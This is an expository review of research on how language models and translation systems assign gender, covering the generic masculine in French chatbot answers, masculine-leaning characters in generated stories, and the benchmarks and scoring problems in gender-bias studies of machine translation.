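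The experiment also tests the effect of mentioning particular men and women unequally, not the effect of the generic masculine. A story without women has no mixed groups, so its masculine plurals refer to men, and a story without men has only feminine plurals. The output counts, however, may include generic uses, such as *los médicos* for a hospital's whole medical staff.

To test the effect of the generic masculine, researchers would retrain a model on two versions of the same stories that differ only in the wording for mixed groups, with *los profesores* in one and *los profesores y las profesoras* in the other. Any difference between the retrained models would then come from the wording. They would also have to count references to individual men and women separately from references to groups, because a model might learn to name both genders in the plural and still write mostly about men.

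## What language models write when gender is left open

When a user asks a chatbot how some medicines cause weight gain, the answer will probably mention people, even though the question did not. A model writing in French then has to choose between the generic masculine *les patients*, the double form *les patients et les patientes* and a neutral phrase such as *les personnes traitées* (the people receiving treatment). Doyen and Todirascu measured how often models choose the generic masculine in such answers. Other researchers have studied which gender a model gives to a single person or character when the request does not specify one. A masculine pronoun is also a masculine default in that case, but it is not a generic masculine, because it refers to one individual.

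### Generic questions in French

Doyen and Todirascu started with 232,570 pairs of French requests and answers from four collections. People wrote two of the collections, a set of questions and answers from French Wikipedia users and the French part of the Open Assistant dataset. The other two are a translated dataset from Anthropic and a set of pairs generated by GPT-3.5.

The researchers wanted only generic requests, which refer to no specific individual. They used a program that analyses grammar to remove requests containing a name, a noun for a person after a word like *mon* (my) or *ce* (this), or *qui* (who), which invites an answer about somebody in particular. This left 42,896 requests without a masculine noun for people, such as "Can goldfish survive in mint syrup?", and 4,556 with a generic masculine, such as "What are the requirements to become a lifeguard?", which uses the masculine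 *sauveteur*. They drew 10,000 requests from the first group.

To find generic masculines in the answers, the researchers compiled a list of 16,652 French nouns for people from dictionaries and databases. Many of these nouns have other meanings, such as *facteur*, which means both "postman" and "factor", so GPT-4o mini checked whether each noun referred to a person in its context. The researchers tested it on 2,013 nouns that two people had labelled. Its agreement with their labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.855, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two people's agreement with each other was 0.944.

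The program also discarded answers with names or other signs of a particular man, and counted the remaining masculine nouns for people as generic. The count still included some specific masculines. In answers to the requests with a generic masculine, the second most common masculine noun was *homme* (man), which can also mean humankind, and the ninth was *monsieur*, which always refers to a man.

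Doyen and Todirascu then calculated three ratios for each model, all with the same denominator:

- **Masculine ratio:** generic masculines / all nouns for people
- **Inclusive ratio:** inclusive forms / all nouns for people
- **Neutral ratio:** neutral nouns / all nouns for people

Inclusive forms are pairs such as *il ou elle* (he or she), spellings such as *utilisateur·ices* (users) and new pronouns such as *iel*. The neutral nouns are *personne*, *individu* and *gens* (people). If ten nouns for people include six generic masculines and two uses of *personne*, the masculine ratio is 60% and the neutral ratio 20%. The ratios may not add up to 100%, because nouns like *élève* (pupil), which have one form for both genders, count only toward the total.

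The six models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 3. The table shows their answers to the requests without a masculine noun, along with the answers in the two human-written collections.

| Answers by | Answers with a generic masculine | Same share, only answers that mention people | Masculine ratio | Inclusive ratio | Neutral ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
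| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.7% | 69.1% | 55.6% | 0.25% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.6% | 75.6% | 58.0% | 0.11% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.0% | 73.6% | 58.9% | 0.36% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.8% | 72.1% | 54.5% | 0.84% | 15.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 26.6% | 75.8% | 56.7% | 0.09% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 27.7% | 72.4% | 54.2% | 0.28% | 18.0% |
| People (Open Assistant) | 22.9% | 73.9% | 64.8% | 0.75% | 19.0% |
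| People (Wikipedia) | 30.9% | 72.8% | 60.8% | 0.35% | 14.5% |

On average, 27.57% of the models' answers contained a generic masculine. That figure is low mainly because most answers did not mention people. Of the answers that did, 69% to 76% contained a generic masculine, and no model differed significantly from either group of human writers.

The Open Assistant writers used a generic masculine in significantly fewer of their answers than any model did. This is because they mentioned people less often, in 31% of their answers compared with 35% to 41% for the models, judging from the first two columns. The writers' masculine ratio is the highest in the table.

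These results look more like reproduction of the convention than amplification. Models that amplified it would use the generic masculine more often than people do in similar text, but all six had a lower masculine ratio than both human collections. The comparison is loose, because only 677 of the 10,000 requests came from those collections, and the people answered only the questions in their own collection. Their answers are also not the models' training text, so the comparison could miss a small amplification of that text.

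Inclusive forms were rare. Llama 3 used them most, in 0.92% of its answers, and sometimes got them wrong. In a vocabulary list, it wrote *Mari(e)* for "husband/wife", although the French for "wife" is *femme*.

When the request contained a generic masculine, 78.55% of the answers did too. Part of the increase comes from the subject matter, since requests such as how to become a lifeguard are about people. The published shares imply that 76% to 88% of these answers mention people, about twice as many as before. The wording also changed, with the average masculine ratio rising from 56% to 79% and the neutral ratio falling from 16% to 7%. The models seem to continue in the style of the request.

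The size of this effect is uncertain. The filter for particular men removed 28% to 66% of answers to the first group of requests, depending on the model, but hardly any to the second. The 78.55% figure therefore probably includes more references to actual men, as the frequency of *monsieur* suggests.

All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. The results may not carry over to those, especially if post-training has changed. Instructions can also change the style, as Schmidt and Hess found for German when they told models to write neutrally.

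### What follows a neutral noun

Researchers can adapt the experiments in which readers judged sentences about "some of the women" by replacing the readers' judgments with the probability that a model assigns to each continuation. This shows which continuations are likely after a neutral or paired form, which counting the forms in the model's answers does not show.

Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025), in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, tested language models with 44 sentence pairs from a French experiment, translated into English and German. The first sentence introduces a group, as in "The athletes were waiting on the steps." The second begins "It was obvious that some of the", and they compared the probabilities of "men", "women" and "people" as the next word. To name the group, they used 34 sets of three nouns in English, such as "sportsmen", "sportswomen" and "athletes", and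 ten occupations in German, each in eight forms: the masculine, the feminine, the pair in both orders, and spellings with a capital I, colon, asterisk or underscore.

The largest English model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, usually gave the highest probability to the word that matched the first sentence, so "women" was most likely after "sportswomen" and "people" after "athletes". Its probabilities for the less likely words leaned masculine. After a neutral noun, "men" was about three times as likely as "women". After a feminine noun, "people" was 21% less likely than "men", although "people" can include the women just mentioned and "men" cannot. The smaller English models behaved similarly, except for a version of GPT-2 given extra training on gender-neutral text.

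The one German model, Leo Mistral 7B, gave *Männer* (men) a higher probability than *Frauen* (women) or *Personen* (persons) after all eight forms, including the feminine. The gender of the continuation accounted for 33% of the variation in the probabilities, and whether it matched the first sentence accounted for only 5%. In the English plural sentences, gender accounted for 3% and the match for 19%.

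In German, every gender-fair form raised the probability of *Frauen* and *Personen*, but neither word became more probable than *Männer*. Gender-fair forms also make readers think of women more often.

The German result may reflect how often *Männer* follows *einige* rather than how the model interprets the group. The English sentence refers to "some of the men", who must belong to the group, but the German *einige Männer* (some men) could be other people nearby. A model that favours *Männer* because it is common after *einige* would give it a high probability whatever the first sentence contained. The preference for *Männer* even after *Tierärztinnen* (women vets) fits this explanation better than a masculine reading of neutral forms.

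The German model also showed less masculine bias when it could write freely. Bartl and colleagues had it complete 160 sentences, and a native speaker among them labelled the results. In 100 cases the continuation referred back to the group. After gender-fair forms the model generally used neutral references, and after pairs it used pairs again, often because it repeated the earlier phrase. The English models also kept to the gender of the first sentence in the vast majority of the 396 continuations that referred back to it. A model forced to choose between three words can thus show a preference that rarely appears in the text a user would see.

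### Invented characters

When a model writes a story, it usually has to give its characters a gender. For *Gender Representation Bias Analysis in LLM-Generated Czech and Slovenian Texts* (2025), Derner and Batistič asked models for 100 short stories in each language, each set in a place such as a call centre. A stronger model then listed every word that referred to a person and showed gender, which in Czech and Slovenian includes verbs and adjectives as well as nouns and pronouns. The table gives the ratios of masculine to feminine words.

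| Model | Czech | Slovenian |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.24 | 1.03 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.80 | 1.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.77 | 1.75 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 3.01 | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 5.11 | 2.22 |
| GaMS 1B | not tested | 1.71 |

The models' ratios in Czech differed by a factor of five, although all the models answered the same requests. Czech grammar alone therefore cannot explain a high ratio. The three models known to have 7 billion parameters or fewer had the highest ratios in Czech, but this pattern is weaker in Slovenian.

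Derner and Batistič suggest that the generic masculine may be more widespread in Czech than in Slovenian, which would help explain why the Czech ratios are generally higher, but they did not test this. They also used separate labelling models for the two languages, with F-scores of 82.9% for Czech and 78.6% for Slovenian, so small differences between the two columns mean little.

They counted generic masculines as masculine, arguing that readers tend to think of men. In a story, however, individual characters probably contribute far more words than groups do. One of their examples begins with a woman, Petra, who takes a breath and picks up the phone. Her name and both verbs are feminine, so this one sentence adds three feminine words. A ratio near 1 therefore mainly means that women feature about as prominently as men.

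GPT-4o mini wrote stories in Czech and Slovenian that were nearly balanced between female and male characters, but in French it used a generic masculine in 73.6% of the answers that mention people. The languages and tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a developer could plausibly teach a model to write about more women without changing how it refers to groups.

English animal stories show a much stronger lean. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models complete a short text in which an animal says, for example, "I must go to the river" and arrives there. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination and the sampling temperature, and collected 23,800 stories. A program identified the pronouns that referred to the animal, with an average F-score of 95% on 200 stories that the researchers labelled by hand.

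The animal was masculine in 40.6% of the stories and feminine in 2.2%. In the remaining 57.2%, the model called it "it" or repeated a name like "the bear". The model almost never used singular "they". The next table includes results from 1,327 people who completed nearly the same text for a survey by The Pudding, a data-journalism outlet. The last column gives the masculine share of the stories in which the animal had a gender.

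| Stories by | "It" or animal's name only | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine share where gendered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
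| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

Newer models are not necessarily more balanced. GPT-5.1, one of the newest in the study, had the largest share of masculine characters, well above the older GPT-4o. More than half of all feminine characters were cats. Bears were feminine in 8 of 3,400 stories.

Unlike the French answers, these stories suggest amplification. People also preferred masculine animals, but they wrote about one feminine animal for every three masculine ones, while the models wrote about one for every nineteen. The survey's only destination was the river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories, which had one for every eleven. The Pudding's readers may also not be typical writers, and their stories are a stand-in for the children's books and other fiction that the models learned from.

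Changing the temperature had little effect, as the temperature formula predicts for such extreme odds if a model chooses the pronoun in one step. At odds of nineteen to one, raising the temperature from 0.75 to 1.25 would increase the feminine share of gendered stories only from about 2% to 9%.

### Whether neutral wording hides a masculine default

*Neutrality Bites* argues that gender-neutral output can hide a male bias, and the data clearly support this part of its argument. The models avoided gender in 57% of the stories, which looks like a good result on its own, but the animals that were gendered were almost always male. A single score that treats "it" as fair would miss this imbalance, and a masculine-to-feminine ratio alone would not show how many stories were neutral.

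Finkley and colleagues also argue that relying on neutrality can make the imbalance worse, and the river stories offer some support for this. Compared with the people in the survey, the models wrote about a fifth fewer masculine characters and about four fifths fewer feminine ones. Neutral characters seem to have replaced feminine ones much more often than they replaced masculine ones.

The differences between models fit the argument less well, because across these six models, a high share of neutral stories does not predict a more masculine balance among the gendered ones. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often, and its gendered stories came closest to the human balance. GPT-5.1 avoided gender least often and had one of the most lopsided results. Mistral Medium does fit the argument, with many neutral characters and only nine feminine ones in 4,200 stories.

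It is also uncertain why the models avoid gender. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers use neutral wording to counteract the models' known gender bias. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, calls this a hypothesis in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) and says of the models that "we can only poke at them from the outside". Another possible explanation is that many people call an animal "it" in ordinary English. In the survey, people avoided gender in 64% of their stories about birds.

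### Generic "he" and singular "they" in English

Each of these stories is about a particular character, such as a bear on its way to the river, so they do not show how models complete a generic sentence like "The reader may skip this chapter if". Most tests of current models also leave out the generic "they" and cover only what *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* calls the specific singular "they", as in "our lawyer and their trainees".

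In a singular version of their experiment, Bartl and colleagues tested sentences such as "The athlete was waiting on the steps. It was obvious that", followed by "he", "she" or "they". After neutral nouns, Qwen 2.5 gave "he" the highest probability, nearly nine times that of "they", with "she" in between. Even after a feminine noun like "sportswoman", "they" was 31% less likely than "he".

The result shows a strong masculine default for a particular person of unknown gender, but it is weaker evidence about the use of "he" for people in general. Some of the neutral nouns replace words such as "swordsman", for roles that many people associate with men, so stereotypes may explain part of the default. Qwen 2.5 was also a pretrained model, and post-training can change which pronouns a chatbot uses.

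Chatbots sometimes favour "she" instead. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) gave 22 models sentences such as "My friend is a doctor" and recorded the pronouns the models used in the text that followed. The sentences covered 80 occupations, half dominated by men and half by women. Claude Sonnet 4 used "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%. Llama 4 also favoured "she". In most models, "they" made up less than 10% of the pronouns for people with a stated occupation. It was more common in sentences about hobbies and personality, at 27% to 32% for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.

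Shan and colleagues interpret the preference for "she" as overcorrection by developers who wanted to reduce earlier male bias. That would also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model in the same series, wrote nine masculine animals for every feminine one. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected developers to have corrected their models for doctors and flight attendants but not for talking bears. Both explanations are inferred from the models' output, because the companies have not published the relevant training data.

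Models also add gendered pronouns when they rewrite text that has none. In *ProText*, a study from Apple, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short English texts in a journalistic or humorous style. When a text contained "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender in fewer than 5% of cases. When it contained "they" or no pronoun, the models often introduced a gender, following the stereotype if the noun had one. With nouns that suggest neither gender, such as "healthcare worker", they added "he" more often than "she".

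Sometimes the models treat singular "they" as a plural. In one text that mentioned a roofer and continued "They came pretty quickly", Gemini changed the roofer to "These guys". GPT-4o also changed a "salesperson" to a "salesman". Both models kept or introduced neutral wording in other texts, so they can write singular "they" but handle it inconsistently.

The evidence on general statements is much thinner. Bartl and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Connor Baumler and Rachel Rudinger that tested whether models could work out whom a pronoun refers to. The models had less trouble with generic "they" than with "they" for a specific person, but the study didn't test which pronouns models write.

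Current chatbots probably use "they" or rephrase to avoid a pronoun in most general statements, because recent English prose uses generic "he" less than older prose and developers can reinforce the newer habit in post-training. This is an inference, since none of these studies counted generic "he" in models' output. Researchers could test it by asking each model for a few hundred rules and pieces of advice about "a tenant", "an applicant" or "the reader", and counting the pronouns that refer back to those nouns. They would need to exclude answers where the noun refers to a particular person.

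## How translation systems choose a gender the source does not give

The English sentence "The doctor finished the shift" does not show whether the doctor is a woman or a man. Spanish has *la médica* for a woman and *el médico* for a man, and by convention the masculine also covers a doctor of unknown gender. A system translating into Spanish usually has to use one of these forms, and it picks the one its training has made more likely.

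### One sentence, word by word

A translation system reads the whole English sentence, then writes the Spanish translation one token at a time, with probabilities that depend on the English sentence and the Spanish already written. In an invented example, it gives *El* a probability of 85% as the first word and *La* 15%. A masculine noun such as *médico* is almost certain after *El*, and a feminine one after *La*, so the article fixes the doctor's gender before the noun appears. The remaining words, *terminó el turno*, are the same in both versions, because the verb has no gender and the second *el* belongs to *turno* (shift), which is always masculine.

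Developers usually have translation systems return the likeliest wording, so the system in the example would write *El médico* every time.

Other words in the sentence must then agree with the chosen gender. In Spanish, "The doctor was tired and surrounded by patients" becomes either "El médico estaba cansado y rodeado de pacientes" or "La médica estaba cansada y rodeada de pacientes". The article, noun, adjective and participle all differ, so one early choice adds either four masculine or four feminine words to the text.

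Translation systems sometimes choose two different genders for the same person in one sentence. The English line "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice" in *ConGA* gives no clue to the gender of the person addressed. TowerInstruct, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, made the person feminine in the first half of the Italian sentence (*asciutta*, dry) and masculine in the second (*il bravo*).

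### When the text reveals a woman

In "The doctor finished the shift because she was tired", the pronoun comes after the noun, but the system processes it before writing the first Spanish word. The correct translation is "La médica terminó el turno porque estaba cansada". A system that fails to use "she" writes "El médico terminó el turno porque estaba cansado". Because the Spanish has no subject pronoun, a reader cannot tell from that sentence that the English was about a woman. A partial failure uses the masculine *el médico* and the feminine *cansada* for the same person.

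The clue to a person's gender may also come a sentence later, as in "The doctor finished the shift. Then she went home." A system that translates one sentence at a time cannot use "she" to choose the gender of "the doctor" in Spanish. If it chooses the masculine, most readers will continue to take the doctor for a man, because its translation of the second sentence, "Luego se fue a casa", has no gendered word.

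Researchers have mostly tested systems on single sentences. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, reviewed 133 papers published up to 2024, and 118 of them did so. Older neural systems could process only about 512 tokens at once, whereas Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take up to 2 million. Current chatbots can therefore find a clue to someone's gender many pages away, but single-sentence tests do not measure how well they do this.

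### Three causes of a masculine form

A system may write a masculine form because the target language uses the masculine for unknown gender, because people associate the occupation with men, or because the system failed to use a clue in the text. A single translation rarely shows which of these was the cause. The next table lists the Spanish nouns that four imaginary systems would write.

| English sentence | Follows convention, uses clues | Follows stereotype, uses clues | Follows convention, ignores clues | Follows stereotype, ignores clues |
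|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor finished the shift. | *médico* | *médico* | *médico* | *médico* |
| The nurse finished the shift. | *enfermero* | *enfermera* | *enfermero* | *enfermera* |
| The doctor finished the shift because she was tired. | *médica* | *médica* | *médico* | *médico* |
| The nurse finished the shift because he was tired. | *enfermero* | *enfermero* | *enfermero* | *enfermera* |

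All four systems translate the first sentence identically, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The sentence about a nurse of unstated gender separates systems that default to the masculine from those that follow stereotypes, and the sentence about a female doctor identifies systems that ignore gender clues in the source. The third system translates the male nurse correctly only because it always uses the masculine, so a correct translation proves little by itself. A good test therefore needs ambiguous sentences about several kinds of occupation, plus pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun.

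Without such comparisons, a researcher can easily blame the wrong cause. *Gender bias in machine learning* uses labour statistics to classify masculine translations. It treats a masculine translation of "plumber" as a reflection of the low number of women in the trade, but a masculine translation of "professor" as a stereotype, because only 56% of British university teachers are men. But a translator with no stereotype would also use the masculine for "professor" when following the generic masculine convention.

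### The early record

In 2014, the historian of science Londa Schiebinger drew attention to translation tools that defaulted to "he". She had described the problem to Google staff and other specialists at a workshop, and after about twenty minutes they told her, "We can fix that!" In February 2025, Savoldi and colleagues found that Google Translate and DeepL still turned two Finnish sentences with the gender-neutral pronoun *hän* into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." A masculine convention alone would have produced "he" twice, so the "she" must have come from a stereotype.

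The first papers in the review date from 2016, and much of the earliest work concerned the speaker's gender. "I am tired" needs a masculine or feminine adjective in Italian, depending on who is talking. In 2018, Eva Vanmassenhove and colleagues improved this agreement by giving the system a tag with the speaker's gender.

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a test that later studies have often adapted. It consists of English sentences about two people with occupations, such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", where the pronoun is meant to show that the doctor is a woman. One program finds the word for "doctor" in the translation, and another identifies its gender from its form. Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial and two academic systems translating into eight languages, and all six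 made significantly biased errors in every one.

*Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) explains the two gaps reported alongside accuracy. One compares results on sentences about men with results on sentences about women. The other compares results on sentences that fit a stereotype, such as those about male doctors and female nurses, with results on sentences that contradict it. A strongly negative gap is as undesirable as a strongly positive one, because it means the system performs better on women or on the less typical gender.

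WinoMT scores each translation against a single correct gender, but Savoldi and colleagues point out that sentences of this type allow more than one interpretation. The doctor might, for instance, have asked the nurse to help some other woman.

### Ambiguous occupations in French and Greek

Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, ran the ambiguous-nurse test on a large scale. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 9,805 short English texts covering all 436 occupations in an international classification, and experts discarded any text that revealed a gender. Six systems then translated the texts into French and Greek. Claude also identified the gender of each occupation in the translations, and was more than 98% accurate on separate test texts.

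The team's measure, GRAPE, compares the share *p* of masculine forms with a reference share *r*:

GRAPE = (*p* − *r*) / *r*

If the reference is an even split, a system that writes the masculine 96% of the time scores (0.96 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.92. The published scores correspond to masculine shares of 83% to 97% in French and 79% to 99% in Greek. To test for stereotypes, the team grouped occupations by people's ratings from a 1975 study. The following French shares are converted back from the scores.

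| System | Stereotypically male occupations | Neutral occupations | Stereotypically female occupations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| M2M100 | 98% | 99% | 71% |
| Google Translate | 98% | 98% | 55% |
| NLLB 600M | 98% | 97% | 54% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 98% | 94% | 46% |
| NLLB 1.3B | 90% | 84% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 | 98% | 93% | 39% |

The systems wrote neutral occupations in the masculine almost as often as stereotypically male ones (middle column), which stereotype cannot explain but the generic masculine convention would predict. Stereotype also had an effect, since the systems mainly departed from the masculine for jobs that people associate with women (last column).

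On average, a system also used the same gender in every text for 293 of the 436 occupations, whatever story or news report surrounded the noun. A system that always returns the most likely wording would produce this pattern even if its probabilities only moderately favored one gender.

The results did not follow the labour market closely either. More than 90% of administrative and specialised secretaries in France were women in 2023, but most systems made secretaries masculine in over 80% of the French texts. French convention allows *le secrétaire* for a secretary of unknown gender, so this mismatch does not prove that any one text contains an error.

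### Ambiguous people in real sentences

That study used artificial texts, each built around an occupation. *ConGA* used English sentences from TED talks, in which the ambiguous person is often "I", "you" or "they". TowerInstruct and mBART, an older multilingual model from Meta, translated them into Italian. A trained linguist then labelled every English word for a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, and every Italian word that showed a person's gender as masculine or feminine. Of the 1,559 English labels, 909 were "ambiguous".

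TowerInstruct and mBART each gave a gender to 250 people whose gender was ambiguous in the source. TowerInstruct made 215 of them masculine (86%), mBART made 221 masculine (88%), and both made the rest feminine. Many other ambiguous people received no gender in the translation, because Italian can omit the pronoun and some adjectives have one form for both genders.

Two details of the design affect these shares. *ConGA* treats a person known only by a first name as ambiguous, so a masculine adjective for a man called Brendan can count as a default if no pronoun identifies him. TowerInstruct ran at a temperature of 0.2, which raises a 60% preference for the masculine in a two-way choice to 88%. The output is therefore better evidence of which gender the model preferred than of how strongly it preferred it.

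Both models made far fewer mistakes when the English did show a gender. Among people whose gender also appeared in the Italian, TowerInstruct was right for all 173 men and 104 of 112 women, and mBART was right for 165 of 167 men and 88 of 113 women. In one sentence, about women who had to leave their jobs because their husbands would not let them work, both models wrote the feminine *sposate* (married) but mistakenly used the masculine pronoun *li* (them) for the same women.

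### What a model assumes without a clue

*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's default gender from its use of clues. The study made a neutral version of the 3,888 WinoMT sentences by replacing "he" and "she" with "they", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". It defines the model's prior bias as the share of masculine nouns in the Italian translations of this neutral set.

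Their second measure, minimal pair accuracy, comes from their earlier paper *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025). It uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as two sentences about a librarian, one with "she" and one with "he". A model gets credit for a pair only if it gets both sentences right, so a model that always writes *il bibliotecario* or always writes *la bibliotecaria* gets no credit.

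The three main models are all decoder-only, meaning they read a prompt and continue it, like the models behind chatbots. Earlier translation systems had one part to read the source and another to write the translation. Llama 2 is Meta's general-purpose model from 2023. TowerBase is Llama 2 after more pretraining, partly on parallel corpora, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase after post-training on translation tasks.

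| Model | Masculine with "they" | Correct for men | Correct for women | Both sentences of a pair correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 | 85.3% | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 85.6% | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 75.2% | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% |

Llama 2 seems to translate references to men accurately, but it changed the noun's gender to match the pronoun in only about one pair in eight. Most of its correct masculine forms would have been masculine whatever the pronoun was. More pretraining on translations did not help. Post-training reduced the masculine default by ten percentage points and nearly tripled the number of pairs the model got right, although its accuracy for men fell.

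Larger and newer systems were not generally more accurate. The older mBART got 38.5% of pairs right, slightly more than TowerInstruct, while OPUS-MT, another older system, got 6.1%.

Post-training also seems to have done little to reduce stereotyping. TowerInstruct was 26 points more accurate on sentences that fit a stereotype than on sentences that contradict one, compared with a gap of 25 points for Llama 2. A model can thus use the masculine as a default less often and still rely on stereotypes as much as before.

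Manna and colleagues also measured attention, the weight that a model gives to other words while it processes one. In one of the components that responded most to "she", the weight on the pronoun rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of this rise came before post-training, when the translations had not yet improved. Extra pretraining may have taught the model to give the pronoun more weight, and post-training to use it when translating. The evidence is correlational, because nobody altered these weights to test their effect on the translations.

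TowerInstruct's 52% for women in this test is far below its 93% (104 of 112) in *ConGA*. Differences between the tests could explain the gap. The TED sentences come from real speech and often contain a word like "women", while WinoMT relies on one pronoun and sets many of its sentences against a stereotype. WinoMT also counts a translation as wrong if the program cannot detect a gender, as happened with 12.8% of TowerInstruct's translations. Accuracy on WinoMT is therefore a poor guide to how often a user would see a woman translated as a man.

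More recent models still make such mistakes. When Manna and colleagues asked ChatGPT in September 2025 to translate a sentence that called a farmer "she", it used the masculine *il contadino*.

### Translating from Basque

Basque has no gendered pronouns, so a test does not have to remove or balance them as it does in English. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) therefore translated WinoMT into Basque, corrected the sentences by hand and adapted them to local life. The resulting test set has 1,827 sentences covering 78 occupations. Fifteen systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, translated the sentences into Spanish, and all but one also translated them into French. Murillo et al. compared the gender the systems gave each occupation with employment figures for the Basque Country.

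Every system favoured masculine forms in both languages. Only "nurse" was regularly feminine more often than the employment figures predicted, and only slightly. "Housekeeper" had the highest masculine score, with an average GRAPE of 23.4 in Spanish. The score is so high because only 3.5% of Basque housekeepers are men, while about 85% of translations used a masculine form. An occupation in which half the workers are men cannot score above 1 even if a system always uses the masculine, so the scores of different occupations are hard to compare.

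The systems' use of feminine forms partly followed the real share of women in each occupation. The correlation between the two was 0.49 for GPT-5 in Spanish, the highest in the study, and 0.07 for the smallest Llama 3.1 model. A correlation of 0.49 means that the employment figures account for about a quarter of the variation between occupations in how often that model used feminine forms. A system could still have a high correlation while using too few feminine forms overall, for example if it wrote nurses in the feminine 40% of the time and almost never used the feminine for other occupations.

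A second experiment reversed the direction to test whether systems translate sentences about men better. The team wrote a masculine and a feminine version of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences that mention people, then scored the Basque translations by how closely their wording matched reference translations.

The differences were mostly small. Of 60 comparisons across all systems and both source languages, five were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. Three of the significant differences, all from Spanish, favoured masculine sentences, and the other two, both from English, favoured feminine ones.

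The clearest pattern concerned the generic masculine, which appears in 60% of the Spanish sentences. For three systems (NLLB, Itzuli and Elia), the advantage of the masculine version was larger when the original used a masculine for people in general, as in "Los parisinos tienen reputación de egocéntricos" (Parisians have a reputation for being self-centred). Murillo and colleagues suggest that systems handle this form better because it is more common in Spanish text. The feminine version, *las parisinas*, also has a narrower meaning, so the comparison is between an ordinary sentence and an unusual one. The result may depend as much on how familiar the sentence is as on gender.

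### When a masculine translation is an error

A masculine form is an error in Spanish or Italian if the source identifies the person as a woman, as with the wives both models referred to as *li*, but it is ordinary usage for groups of unknown composition. Another *ConGA* sentence describes people who questioned a suspect and "were completely convinced of his guilt". Both models wrote the masculine plural *convinti*, as most Italian translators would, and *ConGA* counts this as a masculine default.

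A single person of unknown gender is the hardest case. The convention allows *el médico*, but readers are much less likely to take a singular masculine as neutral than a plural one, as De Backer and De Cuypere found for German. A translator who follows the convention can therefore give readers information that the source did not contain. English has "they", so translating the Finnish sentence as "He is a doctor" is harder to defend than using *el médico* in Spanish.

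*ConGA* accepts that no single choice of this kind is wrong and treats only the imbalance as bias, but one of its scores counts the masculine choices as errors. This score, the precision of masculine forms, is the number of correct ones divided by all masculine marks in the Italian text. For TowerInstruct, it is 173 out of 544, or 32%, although the model never translated a known man as a woman and rarely translated a known woman as a man. A human translator who followed the Italian convention of the generic masculine throughout would also score badly.

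Using an even split as the reference has the same problem. A translator who used the masculine for every ambiguous occupation would get a GRAPE of 1, the maximum, while a system that chose a gender at random for each text would get a perfect 0. Labour statistics would not work either, because a translator does not choose *el médico* after looking up how many doctors are men. The missing reference is what professional translators write when given the same ambiguous sentences, which would let researchers measure how much a system adds to the masculine convention.

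The other meanings of some Italian nouns complicate the scoring further. Manna and colleagues report that Llama 2 and TowerBase never produced *la meccanica* for a female mechanic, and that ChatGPT wrote *la governante* for a male housekeeper. But *la meccanica* is also the ordinary Italian word for the science of mechanics, and *il governante* usually means a ruler, so a good translator might look for a different noun in both cases.

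Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* that nearly all Icelandic occupational nouns are masculine and apply to everyone. In a list of 394 such nouns, 381 were masculine. Masculine pronouns and adjectives that agree with these nouns are also correct for a woman, although a speaker may use feminine ones to make the woman's gender explicit. A test that demands a feminine noun for a woman therefore penalizes correct translations.

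### Scores that favour the masculine version

Developers cannot have people check millions of translations, so they use programs that estimate the quality of a translation from the source and the translation alone. If such a program gives higher scores to masculine forms, it can influence which gender a translation system learns to use and which translation a user sees.

*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 programs that score translations, using English sentences with professional translations in both masculine and feminine forms. When the English left the gender ambiguous, both translations were equally valid, but most programs scored the masculine one higher in most of the eight target languages.

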